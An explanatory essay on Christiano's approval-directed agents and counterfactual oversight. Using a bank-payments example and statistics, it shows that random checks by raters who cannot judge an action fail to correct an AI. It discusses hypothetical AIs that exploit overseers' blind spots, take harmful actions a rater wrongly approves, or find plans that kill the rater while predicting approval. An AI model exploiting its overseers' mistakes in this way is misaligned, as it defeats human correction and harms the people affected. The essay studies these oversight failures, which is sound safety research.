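# Why occasional checks by raters who cannot judge an action fail to correct an AI

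## An AI that predicts approval and only sometimes asks for it

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each of its options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, often assume a goal-directed system, which pursues some objective across many situations, and ask how people could give it the right objective. In the 2010s the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval as an alternative. He expected it to keep most of the benefits of goal-directed behavior while being easier to define and more robust to mistakes.

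Christiano set out the idea in *Approval directed agents*, an article on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles. He imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. For each available action *a*, Arthur estimates R(*a*), the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give the action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(*a*)]. This works without Hugh rating anything, as long as Arthur can estimate well what Hugh would say.

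Arthur chooses the action with the highest expected rating, so his choices depend heavily on how Hugh uses the scale. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the risk. Christiano advises Hugh to rate risky behavior badly unless Arthur knew it to be safe, and to let the ratings reflect how bad the possible outcomes are. If a safe crossing or a necessary stop earns 1, a needless stop earns 0.995 and a collapse earns 0, then stopping has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 0.995. Driving still has 0.99, so Arthur stops.

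According to Christiano, the quality of such an agent's decisions cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. If Arthur can predict Hugh perfectly, the limit is Hugh's own ability. In chess, for example, Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think good, even when other moves are better. If Hugh could not see the point of a brilliant sacrifice even after long thought, Arthur does not play it.

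This arrangement frees Hugh from playing the moves himself. Its main advantage, though, is that the Hugh in the estimate can be much better placed to judge a move than the real one. He can think about each decision for far longer than would be practical, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate very small steps, such as which line of play the program should explore next. Christiano argues that a system built from billions of well-considered small steps could end up much smarter than Hugh.

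Christiano mostly treats the ceiling as a loss of usefulness, because a clever Arthur has to pass up some excellent plans. He also sees that a rule allowing whatever looks good to both parties allows bad actions that look good to both. Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find those actions and take them. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed as well, so that it never searches for actions Hugh would misjudge, since Hugh would not approve of the search. This may well prevent deliberate searching, but it does not stop the agent from taking a bad action that it finds during its ordinary work and that Hugh would approve.

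The agent also needs a way to estimate Hugh's approval. In the easy case that Christiano considers, the agent understands ordinary language, and its designers can ask it what Hugh would say after a few hours of thought. In a harder case, the agent has to learn what "Hugh's approval" means from examples of his ratings. Christiano was less comfortable with this case. He called the approach promising but would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

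### The human in the counterfactual loop

Another of Christiano's essays, *Human in counterfactual loop* on Arbital, describes a way to get those examples with little human effort. People often distinguish three ways of supervising a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment: it can run unsupervised, do what a person tells it ("human in the loop"), or act while a person watches and overrides it if necessary ("human on the loop"). Christiano added a fourth, in which the machine does what it predicts a person would have told it to do and only very rarely consults a real person.

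Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, which Christiano puts at 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. If the coin comes up heads, the system shows a person the decision and the relevant context, and the person gives an answer, possibly long after the decision was made. Otherwise, the system consults nobody. In either case, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and acts as if the person had said it. As long as the system cannot tell in advance how the coin will land, this is an ordinary prediction of the person's answer, conditional on heads.

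The system acts on its prediction before the person answers, perhaps hours before. The answer therefore cannot stop the action that prompted the consultation, and can help only by changing later predictions.

Predicting approval saves human time, which is expensive, and spares the machine from waiting for human answers, which are slow. Someone who has to approve every decision delays the machine and can only glance at each one. Someone who reviews one in 100,000 can spend hours on a decision the machine made in seconds, and can oversee many machines at once. Christiano imagines one operator who is responsible for a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully reviews a few decisions a day. A group, or even a whole electorate, could do the job equally well, because the machines don't have to wait for the verdict. Designers also don't have to write down everything they care about. A rule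 such as "buy any asset whose price will be higher tomorrow" goes wrong if the asset is frozen or the purchase is politically explosive. A person would object in those cases, and a good prediction of that person's judgment would include the objection.

An AI that predicts approval well still has two reasons to ask for it sometimes. One is to keep the operator in practice, though Christiano thinks this is a very weak requirement. The other is to collect training data, and how much a system needs depends on how well it already understands people. A system that understands them well could guess from a colleague's "Please be careful with those boxes" how the colleague would feel about a plan that involves dropping them, while a weaker system may have to ask regularly. In both cases, Christiano writes, the purpose of the consultation is "to provide a concrete experiment for the predictor to predict".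 The experiment shows how the person judges the action, but the scheme has no step that checks whether that judgment is right.

### An engineer and a bank's payments

A bank might use an AI to propose about a thousand changes a day to its payment software, and an engineer to approve or reject them. She is good at her job, but she can follow only some of the changes. If the AI proposes to round a fee up where the bank's price list says to round down, she sees the mistake at once. Another proposed change would resend any transfer to another bank that gets no reply within thirty seconds. This is right if the first message got lost. But if the message arrived and only the reply got lost, the customer pays twice unless the receiving bank's system recognizes the duplicate, which depends on code the engineer has never seen. The change is nine tidy lines long, and she would probably approve it.

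The *predictor* is the learned model that estimates whether the engineer would approve a change. The AI acts on this estimate, so a change goes live when the estimate is favorable. The engineer is the *rater*, the person who approves or rejects an action when asked. The term also covers any helpers, such as colleagues or software tools, since they affect her answer. In a *check*, the coin comes up heads, the rater sees the sampled change, and the system records her answer and learns from it. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, the engineer would get about one check every hundred days. A bank would surely want more. At one change in a thousand, she would get about one a day and could spend the whole day on it.

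*Ground truth* is a verdict on an action that is correct by construction or established by a trusted test, rather than based on anyone's opinion. If the bank's testers plant a fault in a change, they know the change is bad whatever the engineer thinks of it. If they replay a month of recorded transfers with some of the replies removed, they can count the customers who paid twice and learn whether the resend change is bad in that respect. For most changes nobody has a ground truth, which is why the bank needs the engineer's opinion.

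Christiano writes in the Arbital essay on the counterfactual loop that if the predictor is strong, any failure of such a system comes either from the predictor or from something that would also have gone wrong with real human oversight. At the bank, a wrongly rounded fee that goes live is the predictor's failure, because the engineer would have rejected it. The double payments are the second kind of failure, because she would have approved them herself.

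But Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another early writer on alignment, accepted a claim of the same form only "so long as nothing goes wrong". One of his conditions was that people answer the hundredth question the same way whether or not they have actually dealt with the previous ninety-nine. An engineer who reviews every change remembers what she passed last week, and may notice that today's change undoes a safeguard that last week's relied on. If she saw only one change in a thousand, she would lack that memory, and the bank would still suffer failures that full oversight would have caught, even if the AI predicted her answers perfectly.

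Christiano regarded both kinds of failure as unsolved. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, funded his project through its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, with a recommended grant of $50,000. In the project summary, which the institute later posted as *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), he wrote that to be safe, such a system must not cause harm by mispredicting its operator. To be efficient and flexible, it must let the operator give meaningful oversight in domains "too complex for them to reason about unaided". Treating this second problem as a matter of efficiency makes sense if operators reject proposals they cannot follow, because the bank then only loses some good changes. But it is also a safety problem when the engineer does not reject the resend change and customers pay twice.

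### When the prediction and the truth come apart

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, took the idea up again in a March 2026 post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA is Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a family of methods by which Christiano hoped to build approval-directed agents. Byrnes does not think those methods would work very well, but he thinks the intuition behind the agents may be worth keeping. An AI that tries to maximize a human's evaluation of its results does well by deceiving or manipulating the evaluator. If it instead submits each plan to the evaluator's current judgment, the plan "brainwash the evaluator" scores badly and the AI drops it.

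Drawing on a 2018 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Byrnes argues that no person could do the evaluating. The AI would frame its plans in terms of its own inscrutable model of the world, so inspecting even one would be slow at best. It would also need billions or trillions of evaluations, since, as Byrnes points out, even a single human going about his day considers several plans a second. A learned substitute therefore has to replace the supervisor, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute "comes apart from the ground truth".

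For a substitute engineer, the closest thing to a correct answer is what the real engineer would say, and a check compares the two directly. Whether the change is any good is a separate question, which is clearer in the other difficulty that Byrnes describes. An AI meant to invent new nanotechnology might consider a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to be unintelligible. The present-day supervisor doesn't understand the phrase, so a faithful imitation of the supervisor doesn't either. Like Christiano, Byrnes treats this mainly as a limit on what the AI can achieve. But a trained model will produce a rating for any plan it is given, and nothing guarantees that the rating for an unintelligible plan will be low.

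Byrnes's evidence that the arrangement can work comes from people. A man who takes pride in his honesty may have got that pride from someone he admires. He would love this person's approval, but he will not trick the person into giving it, even if he is sure he would get away with it, because he imagines the person being appalled by the trick while he is still considering it. Byrnes says he does not know what this implies for building a safe AI. He returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which treats human social and moral instincts as a possible starting point.

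In the discussion under the March post, Byrnes added that the admired figure might be long dead or a cartoon character, and so unable to supervise anyone. One commenter replied that he could not see how to ground such approval, and asked what feedback loop would correct it if it "diverges from what's actually good". Byrnes answered that he had no plan for alignment and that the post did not contain one.

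The counterfactual loop answers the commenter only if the engineer can judge the change she is asked about. Unlike a cartoon character, she can be asked, and the coin ensures that she sometimes is. Suppose the coin selects the resend change, which the predictor has given a 97% chance of approval. The engineer spends a day on the nine lines, finds nothing wrong and approves. The system records her answer, and the predictor then predicts approval slightly more strongly for similar changes. The bank has paid for a day of careful review, and the double payments are now slightly less likely to be discovered. If she had known how other banks treat repeated messages, or had been able to find out, she would have rejected the change, and the predictor could have learned from her answer.

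The two versions use the same coin, sampling rate and hours of attention. Random sampling can measure how often the predictor and the engineer agree, but the first version provides nothing beyond that agreement. The claim to test is therefore that a sampled approval corrects the AI only if it is better judged than the prediction it checks, where "better judged" still needs an exact definition.

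## What a random check guarantees: agreement with the rater

The usual way to build a predictor is to train a model on past cases that people have labeled, then deploy it. At the bank, the model would train on last year's changes and the engineer's verdicts on them. This year's changes may resemble last year's less and less. The model may also learn from a coincidence. If one careful team wrote all of last year's changes to the currency code, the model may have learned to approve any change to that code, and would then keep doing so after the team has moved on.

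Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, is to use the counterfactual loop's coin flip to pick training cases from live work, after the AI has made its decision. The flip doesn't depend on the content of a change, so the engineer sees a fair sample of all changes. If currency changes make up a tenth of the live work, they make up about a tenth of her reviews, and anything new this month also appears in proportion to its share of the work. An AI that behaved well only on the reviewed changes would have to predict the flip. As long as it cannot, Christiano argues, there can be no noticeable difference between training cases and live cases, and a system that does well on the first must do well on the second.

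He thinks choosing training cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator is overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed to do it. But it takes fairly little extra effort and should still work for very powerful systems. Some unpredictability is essential, though. If the engineer always reviewed the first change of the morning, the AI could learn to behave well only then.

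The alignment writer Wei Dai restated the argument in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) and spelled out another condition, that the system's output must not influence the label. If an engineer reads "97% likely to approve" before she reads the change, she may lean toward approving it, and the prediction then influences the verdict that is supposed to test it. Dai also warned that a system may perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a new kind of case.

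### What "well" means

A random sample lets the bank estimate only what it records about the sampled changes, such as their average length or the share that the engineer rejects. At a check, the system records the engineer's verdict. So "does well on the training cases" can only mean that the predictor's estimates match her verdicts, and that same match carries over to the live cases.

Christiano openly describes the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly". He notes that the traditional description would have the learner trying to solve the underlying problem, with the evaluator supplying some useful data. He prefers his own wording because he wants to be exact about what the system is doing. In practice, the two descriptions are equivalent only where the evaluator rates good solutions highly.

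A test that Christiano proposed in *human in the counterfactual loop* has the same limit. The test records the circumstances of a decision, has people deliberate over it at length, and compares how well the AI and a person predict their conclusion. If the AI predicts better, Christiano thinks the objection to letting it decide becomes much weaker. That seems right when the alternative is a hurried person. But the test only shows that the AI can predict careful human judgment, including any mistakes in it.

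Christiano later separated the two problems in his post *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, on the order of ρ*k*√*T*. With a hundred times as many decisions, the total loss grows only tenfold, so the loss per decision shrinks. This helps little if one change can wipe the bank's ledger, because retraining comes too late.

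His argument that continual training reaches this goal assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. Finding such a measure is the problem he wanted to isolate. Without one, he writes, the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Modest double payments spread over many customers would be an example.

### Two kinds of error, and a habit

A *prediction error* occurs when the predictor expects approval but the rater would object if asked, as with the wrongly rounded fee. A *shared error* occurs when the predictor expects approval and the rater does approve, but the action is bad, as with the change that resends unanswered transfers. Before a check, both may have an estimated 97% chance of approval, and both are live. The rater objects when the fee is checked, but approves the resend change just as they would a sound one.

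Sometimes the rater has no view. Suppose a change swaps the order in which two tables of exchange rates update overnight. The engineer doesn't know whether the order matters, but she approves every overnight change that passes the automated tests, and this one did. If the swap is bad, her approval makes it a shared error by the definition above, even though she hasn't misjudged anything and would also have approved the opposite swap. The predictor will learn this habit very well from random checks, since a simple habit is easier to predict than real judgment.

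Epidemiologists have a formula for what such verdicts are worth. The rater's *catch rate* is the share of bad actions shown to her that she rejects, and her *false alarm rate* is the share of good actions shown to her that she rejects. Together they determine how often she objects:

objection rate = catch rate × share of bad actions + false alarm rate × share of good actions

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to solve this for the unknown share:

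share of bad actions = (objection rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In their example, a rapid HIV test came back positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, and correcting for the test's known error rates cut the estimate to less than half of that. The method fails when the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, because it then divides by zero. An engineer who rejects 2% of overnight changes regardless of their content will reject 2% whether all of them are sound or half are bad. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published the method in 1978, held that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects a disease better than chance.

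### Five hundred approvals out of five hundred

Suppose the predictor has approved 10,000 changes, and 300 of them are bad. If the engineer saw all 300, she would object to 60 and approve 240. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she never objects to a good change. The bank picks 500 of the 10,000 at random for review. One engineer would need well over a year at a day per change, so assume a team with her knowledge and blind spots does the review.

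The sample will contain about 15 bad changes. The team objects to about 3 of them and approves the other 12, along with all the good ones. The predictor learns from the objections. Suppose, generously, that after enough rounds it has learned to turn away all 60 changes the engineer would reject. That leaves 9,940 approved changes, of which 240 are bad. When the team reviews another 500, it approves every one.

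| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Approved changes | 10,000 | 9,940 |
| Bad, and the engineer would object | 60 | 0 |
| Bad, and the engineer would approve | 240 | 240 |
| Expected objections in 500 checks | 3 | 0 |
| Expected approvals of bad changes in 500 checks | 12 | 12 |
| Share of approved changes that are bad | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Statisticians have a quick way to read a clean run like this. Let *p* be the true share of live changes that the engineer would reject. One random check passes without an objection with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

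(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the *rule of three*. With 500 clean checks, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the engineer would object to fewer than 0.6% of the live changes.

The statement is correct, since she would object to none of the changes. Yet 2.4% of them are bad, four times the bound. More checks would not help, because the team could review all 9,940 changes and find no disagreement, and the 240 bad ones would still be live. The sample was large enough to include bad changes. If each check had returned the ground truth, the chance of 500 clean results would have been about 1 in 200,000.

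Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise reviewers to ask how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for thoroughness. Researchers find substantially more side effects with active surveillance and checklists than with passive methods.

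Before the predictor learned, the bank could have used the epidemiologists' formula to correct for the engineer's blind spots. She caught 60 of 300 bad changes, or 20%, and dividing the objection rate of 0.6% by 20% gives the true figure of 3%. After the predictor has learned, the formula breaks down because her catch rate on the live changes is zero, the same as her false alarm rate. Her skill hasn't changed, but the predictor now filters out every change on which her judgment made a difference. If the bank kept using the old catch rate, it would divide an objection rate of zero by 20% and conclude that it had no bad changes left. Edwards and colleagues warn that the error rates have to carry over from the setting where they were measured to the setting where they are used.

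### Absurd predictions and reasonable ones

The predictor did improve by learning to reject the 60 changes, and prediction errors can do much more harm than a badly rounded fee. In a post on Arbital, Christiano argues that act-based agents, which include approval-directed ones, are robust because even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of an action that kills him.

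In a comment under the post, Christiano reports an objection from Yudkowsky. A model of human verdicts might learn the general rule that people approve of whichever action maximizes expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The values the model learns might differ slightly from people's values. It could then predict approval for an action that kills the users, because that action scores highest on the learned values.

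Christiano wrote that to a person this is "a comically bad prediction", so the important question is how hard it is for the model to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He left open how much it seems comical only because we are humans predicting other humans.

The bank could run into a milder version. Suppose the predictor has learned that the engineer approves whatever makes payments faster, which fits a year of her verdicts. The AI then removes the fraud screening, the slowest step. She would reject this almost as soon as she saw it, so a single check would expose the error even if nobody had thought of it in advance, which is an advantage over a fixed set of tests.

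But the engineer can correct an absurd change only if it is checked. At one check per thousand changes, a thousand changes of a given kind go live, on average, before the engineer sees one. At Christiano's rate, a hundred thousand do. Random checks therefore correct absurd errors that keep recurring and that the bank can survive in the meantime, but removing the fraud screening may do its damage the first time.

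For such cases the predictor has to detect its own uncertainty. In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano suggests training a classifier to flag any instruction that has a 1% chance of making a person object vigorously. He expects it to catch most of the instructions that people really would object to.

Whether the predictor is uncertain depends on the data it has seen. Yudkowsky illustrated this with ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", which is a sensible guess from the data but a glaring error to anyone who can see the balls. Yudkowsky gives this gap as the reason to keep people in the loop. A check is also most valuable here, provided that the person can see into the barrel. A person who can't, and who says "red" because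 the last nine were red, only repeats the AI's guess.

He also described a failure that high agreement can hide. Suppose that on about one change in a hundred, the engineer asks for a trial run of the bank's backups. For each change, the best prediction is that she won't ask. A predictor that always acts on the most likely answer agrees with her about 99% of the time, but nobody ever tests the backups.

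Yudkowsky raised a harder case in the *Task-directed AGI* discussion. He expected that a system under strong pressure to find highly rated plans would find one that kills the rater, and would correctly predict that the rater would say "yes" to it. Christiano had already granted that something may go wrong if an AI optimizes its plans to avoid objections, but he thought such optimization should never happen. Under the post on act-based agents, Ryan Carey wrote that actions close to what people ordinarily do may well be safe, but that an AI that searches for the highest-scoring action can end up with an extreme one.

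A later section covers why a person would say "yes" to such a plan. If the plan were checked, that "yes" would count as a success for the predictor, just as it does for the resend change.

### Who notices the mistake?

In his Arbital article on approval-directed agents, Christiano says that these agents seem to "fail gracefully". If the designers get the setup slightly wrong, the agent will probably do mediocre work, whereas a system with slightly wrong goals may work against its users and hide the fact. In his example, an apathetic overseer named Hugh rates actions only superficially, and the agent becomes half-hearted too. Christiano writes that people would soon notice the mistake unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it.

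An agent modeled on a bored overseer plausibly would not be malicious, but it is less certain that anyone would notice its mistake. If the predictor has misread a diligent Hugh, he will notice at a check. But if Hugh really is apathetic, he will approve the action when he checks it, and the predictor will have been right about him. The mistake will then go unnoticed unless someone else finds it or Hugh looks again on a better day. At the bank, a customer might find two identical payments on her statement and call to complain, but that would be luck and not a result of the checks.

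Christiano's exception is also too narrow, because an overseer can approve of concealment without meaning to. Suppose the AI proposes to save disk space by deleting the log of unanswered transfers after a day. The engineer approves because the log is large and nobody seems to read it, and the bank loses the easiest way to trace the double payments.

In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, he acknowledges that his scheme runs into trouble if the overseer can no longer oversee the system effectively. He offers a workaround that he calls "not very good", though good enough to suggest that the obstacle is practical rather than fundamental.

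The post on act-based agents describes a simpler safeguard. Christiano expects that if people can't understand how an action helps them achieve their goals, nobody takes that action. At the bank, this would stop the swap of the exchange-rate tables if the engineer gave up her habit of approving such changes. The resend change would still go live, because she believes she understands all nine lines.

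## When a check carries corrective information

The predictor gets only the engineer's answer from a check, however long she spends on the change. Whether the check can correct the AI therefore depends on how much her answer reveals about the change beyond what the predictor could already infer.

Let Y be whether the change is good, R the rater's answer, and S all the information available to the predictor. At the bank, S includes the text of the change, the results of its automated tests and all the engineer's past verdicts. We can use information theory to measure how these three variables are related.

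The *entropy* of an unknown answer measures how uncertain it is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an answer known in advance has an entropy of zero. An answer with a 97% chance of being "approve" has about 0.19 bits. H(R|S) is the uncertainty about the rater's answer that remains, on average, for someone who knows S.

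The *mutual information* between two unknowns is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. I(R;Y|S) is the mutual information between the engineer's answer and the quality of the change for someone who already knows S. It formally defines *corrective information*, which is what a check reveals about whether an action is good beyond the information the predictor already had.

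### Answers the predictor can foretell

Mutual information is the same in both directions. The engineer's answer reveals as much about the change as the quality of the change would reveal about her answer. The second quantity is easier to work with:

I(R;Y|S) = H(R|S) − H(R|Y,S)

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain about her answer if one also knew whether the change was good. Uncertainty cannot be negative, so

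I(R;Y|S) ≤ H(R|S)

The information a check gives about the change cannot exceed the uncertainty about the answer. If S is enough to predict the answer, the right-hand side is zero and the check carries no corrective information. The bank was in this position once the predictor had learned to block every change that the engineer would reject.

The philosopher Zach Barnett reaches the same result for ordinary opinions in *Belief Dependence*. A student cheating on a logic exam sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth. On Barnett's account, Chad's answer adds no evidence to Beth's, because anyone who knew her answer could have predicted his with certainty. Barnett calls this complete dependence, which in the notation above means H(R|S) is zero.

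The bound is an average, so a single answer can carry much more information. When the predictor gives a 97% chance of approval, an approval carries almost no information, but a rejection, which has a 3% chance, carries about five bits. Most of the value of random checks comes from these rare rejections. The engineer was always going to approve the resend change, though, so checking it would not have produced one.

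Those figures also assume that the engineer approves 97% of the changes to which the predictor assigns a 97% chance of approval. If the predictor is overconfident, the engineer may reject half of those changes, and checking them will produce far more surprises than the predictor's confidence suggests. This matters most when the predictor extrapolates wrongly and assigns a high probability of approval to a bad action unlike anything in its training data.

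A real predictor also fails to learn everything it could from S. For example, last year's verdicts might show that the engineer rejects every change to the fraud screening, but the predictor might have missed the pattern. A check on such a change would then improve the predictor. The bound allows this because it concerns what can be predicted from S, not what a particular model has learned from it. But the bank could have got the same improvement by training the predictor better on the same data, without asking her.

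### Surprise is not enough

Suppose the engineer is tired of checks and decides each one by tossing a coin. Nobody can predict her answers, so H(R|S) is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. Knowing whether the change is good would not help predict them, so H(R|Y,S) is also one bit, and the difference is zero.

Answers chosen by coin flip are obviously worthless. Barnett describes a subtler case, which he calls Noisy Copying. Before answering a logic problem, Chad rolls a die. He writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and otherwise copies hers. If Beth is good at logic, Chad is right more often than not, and nobody can be sure what he will write. But someone who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing more from Chad's than whether he rolled a six.

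An engineer could behave much the same way without dice. On most days she approves whatever passes the automated tests, and on a bad day she sends a few changes back because her inbox is full. Her verdicts would look reasonably accurate because the tests are, and the predictor could never match her verdicts perfectly. The bank might take the remaining disagreement as a sign that her judgment adds something. To find out, it would have to know whether she sends back bad changes more often than good ones, which it can't learn from her verdicts alone.

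So the answer has to be in doubt, and the doubt has to be about something connected with the change. The most reliable way to arrange this is to use a rater who knows relevant things that the AI does not.

### An overseer who knows more than the AI

Christiano modeled this arrangement in a post called *Adequate oversight*. His overseer has strictly finer information than the agent. She knows everything the agent knows, and she can also tell apart some situations that look the same to it. She rates each action by the value she expects it to have, given all she knows, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected rating. The agent therefore maximizes a hybrid:

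the agent's expectation of (the overseer's expectation of the action's value)

The agent uses its own beliefs to estimate the probability of each thing the overseer might turn out to know, then uses her beliefs to value the action in each case. In the bridge example from Christiano's article on approval-directed agents, Hugh, the overseer, knew whether the bridge would hold, and Arthur, the agent, did not.

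Suppose the AI at the bank thinks there is a 60% chance that the receiving bank recognizes duplicate messages. The resend change is worth 10 units to the bank if it does and −100 if it doesn't. An engineer who knows which is true will rate the change at 10 or −100 accordingly. If the AI knows that the engineer knows, it expects a rating of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 and leaves the change alone, even though it doesn't know the answer itself.

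With the hybrid, if the two start from the same beliefs, the AI's average over her better-informed estimates equals its own best estimate of the value, by the law of total expectation. An AI that aims for her rating then also aims for the real value, as far as it can tell. A check in this example would also be very informative, because her answer has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, all of it about whether the change is good.

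The property no longer holds once the agent thinks of arguments that the overseer has not found. In the model, people know everything that follows from the facts they have. Suppose the engineer and the AI both have the receiving bank's code, and she also has the other bank's incident reports. While looking for improvements, the AI works out that the duplicate detection fails for messages that arrive on either side of midnight. The engineer has more facts but has not worked this out, and she rates the change at 10. The AI can foresee both her rating and the harm the change will do, and if it maximizes her rating, it goes ahead with the change.

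Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the requirement more precisely. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A and rewards each of A's outputs *y* with an amount B(*y*). From A's point of view, maximizing this reward is the same as maximizing the output's true value U(*y*) if B(*y*) is an *efficient estimate* of U(*y*) relative to A. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains that an agent's estimates are efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of their errors. B can therefore be wrong often, as long as A never knows whether B will rate a particular output too high or too low.

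A rater can be smarter than an AI and still be unable to judge its action, as a Sudoku example shows. A has to fill in part of a puzzle so that it matches some full solution. A finds a full solution and hands over a piece of it. B is smarter than A and can also solve the puzzle, but the puzzle has many solutions, and most of those B finds do not fit A's piece. B cannot tell whether the piece belongs to any solution, although A knows it does because A has the rest of the solution.

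A commenter on the page noted that this case is fairly easy to repair, because A can simply show the rest of its solution. In a harder example on the page, A has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, and B cannot tell which pictures are clean. Revealing a message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The commenter suggested that in realistic settings the question is how to elicit the arguments against an action. The resend change is more like the cat pictures, because a single transfer with a lost reply can show what is wrong with it, but nothing so brief could show that it is safe.

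The page discusses letting B see how A arrived at its output, so that B has all of A's information. That requires B to understand something about how A thinks, which may be the harder task. Christiano later tried to define when an overseer is better informed, counting thoughts as well as facts. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he describes a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He also asks whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding.

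The efficient-estimate condition protects the bank from an AI that exploits the engineer's mistakes, but a rater can satisfy it without ever correcting the AI. Suppose the AI knows only that 95% of changes of a certain kind are good, and the engineer, who knows no more, rates each of them at 0.95. The AI cannot predict the direction of her error on any of them, so her ratings are efficient relative to the AI. But because she gives every change the same rating, a check reveals nothing about whether a particular change is good.

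Conversely, an engineer may have a known weakness for changes that make payments faster, which an AI could exploit, and still give informative answers about everything else. The bank can use a rater who falls well short of Christiano's ideal to correct mistakes that the AI does not know about. How far short she can fall depends on how often she objects to good changes.

### Informing and overruling

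Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time, in the sense that 50 out of every 1,000 changes it approves are bad. A rater reviews the same changes. She catches 70% of the bad ones but also objects to 30% of the good ones, and her errors are independent of the predictor's, so these rates hold for the changes that it approved. She objects to 35 bad changes and 285 good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a change is bad once she has objected to it is

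35 / (35 + 285) = 11%

Her objection doubles the chance that the change is bad, so it carries information even though she is right only 70% of the time, far less often than the predictor. But eight out of nine of her objections are mistaken. If wrongly blocking a good change harms the bank as much as letting a bad one through, the bank should not block a change on her objection alone.

Another rater also catches 70% of the bad changes but objects to only 2% of the good ones. She makes 35 justified objections and 19 mistaken ones, so the share that are justified rises to 65%, which is enough for her objection to overrule the predictor.

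| Rater | Correct verdicts | Chance of a bad change after an objection | After an approval | Uncertainty about the answer | Corrective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, 30% false alarms | 70% | 11% | 2.2% | 0.90 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Catches 70%, 2% false alarms | 97% | 65% | 1.6% | 0.30 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Makes the same errors as the predictor | 95% | She never objects | 5% | 0 | 0 |

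The answers of the rater with many false alarms are three times as hard to predict as the careful rater's, but they contain about a fifth as much information about the changes, because most of their unpredictability comes from her mistakes.

The rater in the last row approves every change that the predictor approves, including the 50 bad ones, so her reviews are worthless even though she is right 95% of the time. This can happen even if she didn't copy the predictor. Barnett imagines one person who can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions of others who go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the first person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. Even if the millions have never met, anyone who knows one of their verdicts can predict the rest. Similarly,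 an engineer who judges changes by whether the code is tidy and the tests pass will make the same mistakes as a predictor that relies on the same signs, even if the predictor never saw any of her verdicts.

An objection justifies overruling an approval, rather than just informing the decision, when it makes the change more likely to be bad than good. Before any objection, the odds that an approved change is bad are 1 to 19. An objection multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate. This ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3, for the first rater and 70/2, or 35, for the careful one. It has to exceed 19, so a rater who catches 70% of bad changes can object to no more than about 3.7% of good ones. Raters have to be more careful as the predictor improves, and if only 1% of its approvals are bad, the limit drops to about 0.7%.

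The likelihood ratio needed to justify blocking a change depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a bad change costs the bank ten times as much as a good one wrongly blocked, a ratio of 1.9 is enough, and the bank should act even on objections from the rater with many false alarms. If it costs twenty times as much, the bank should block changes with a 5% chance of being bad without waiting for an objection.

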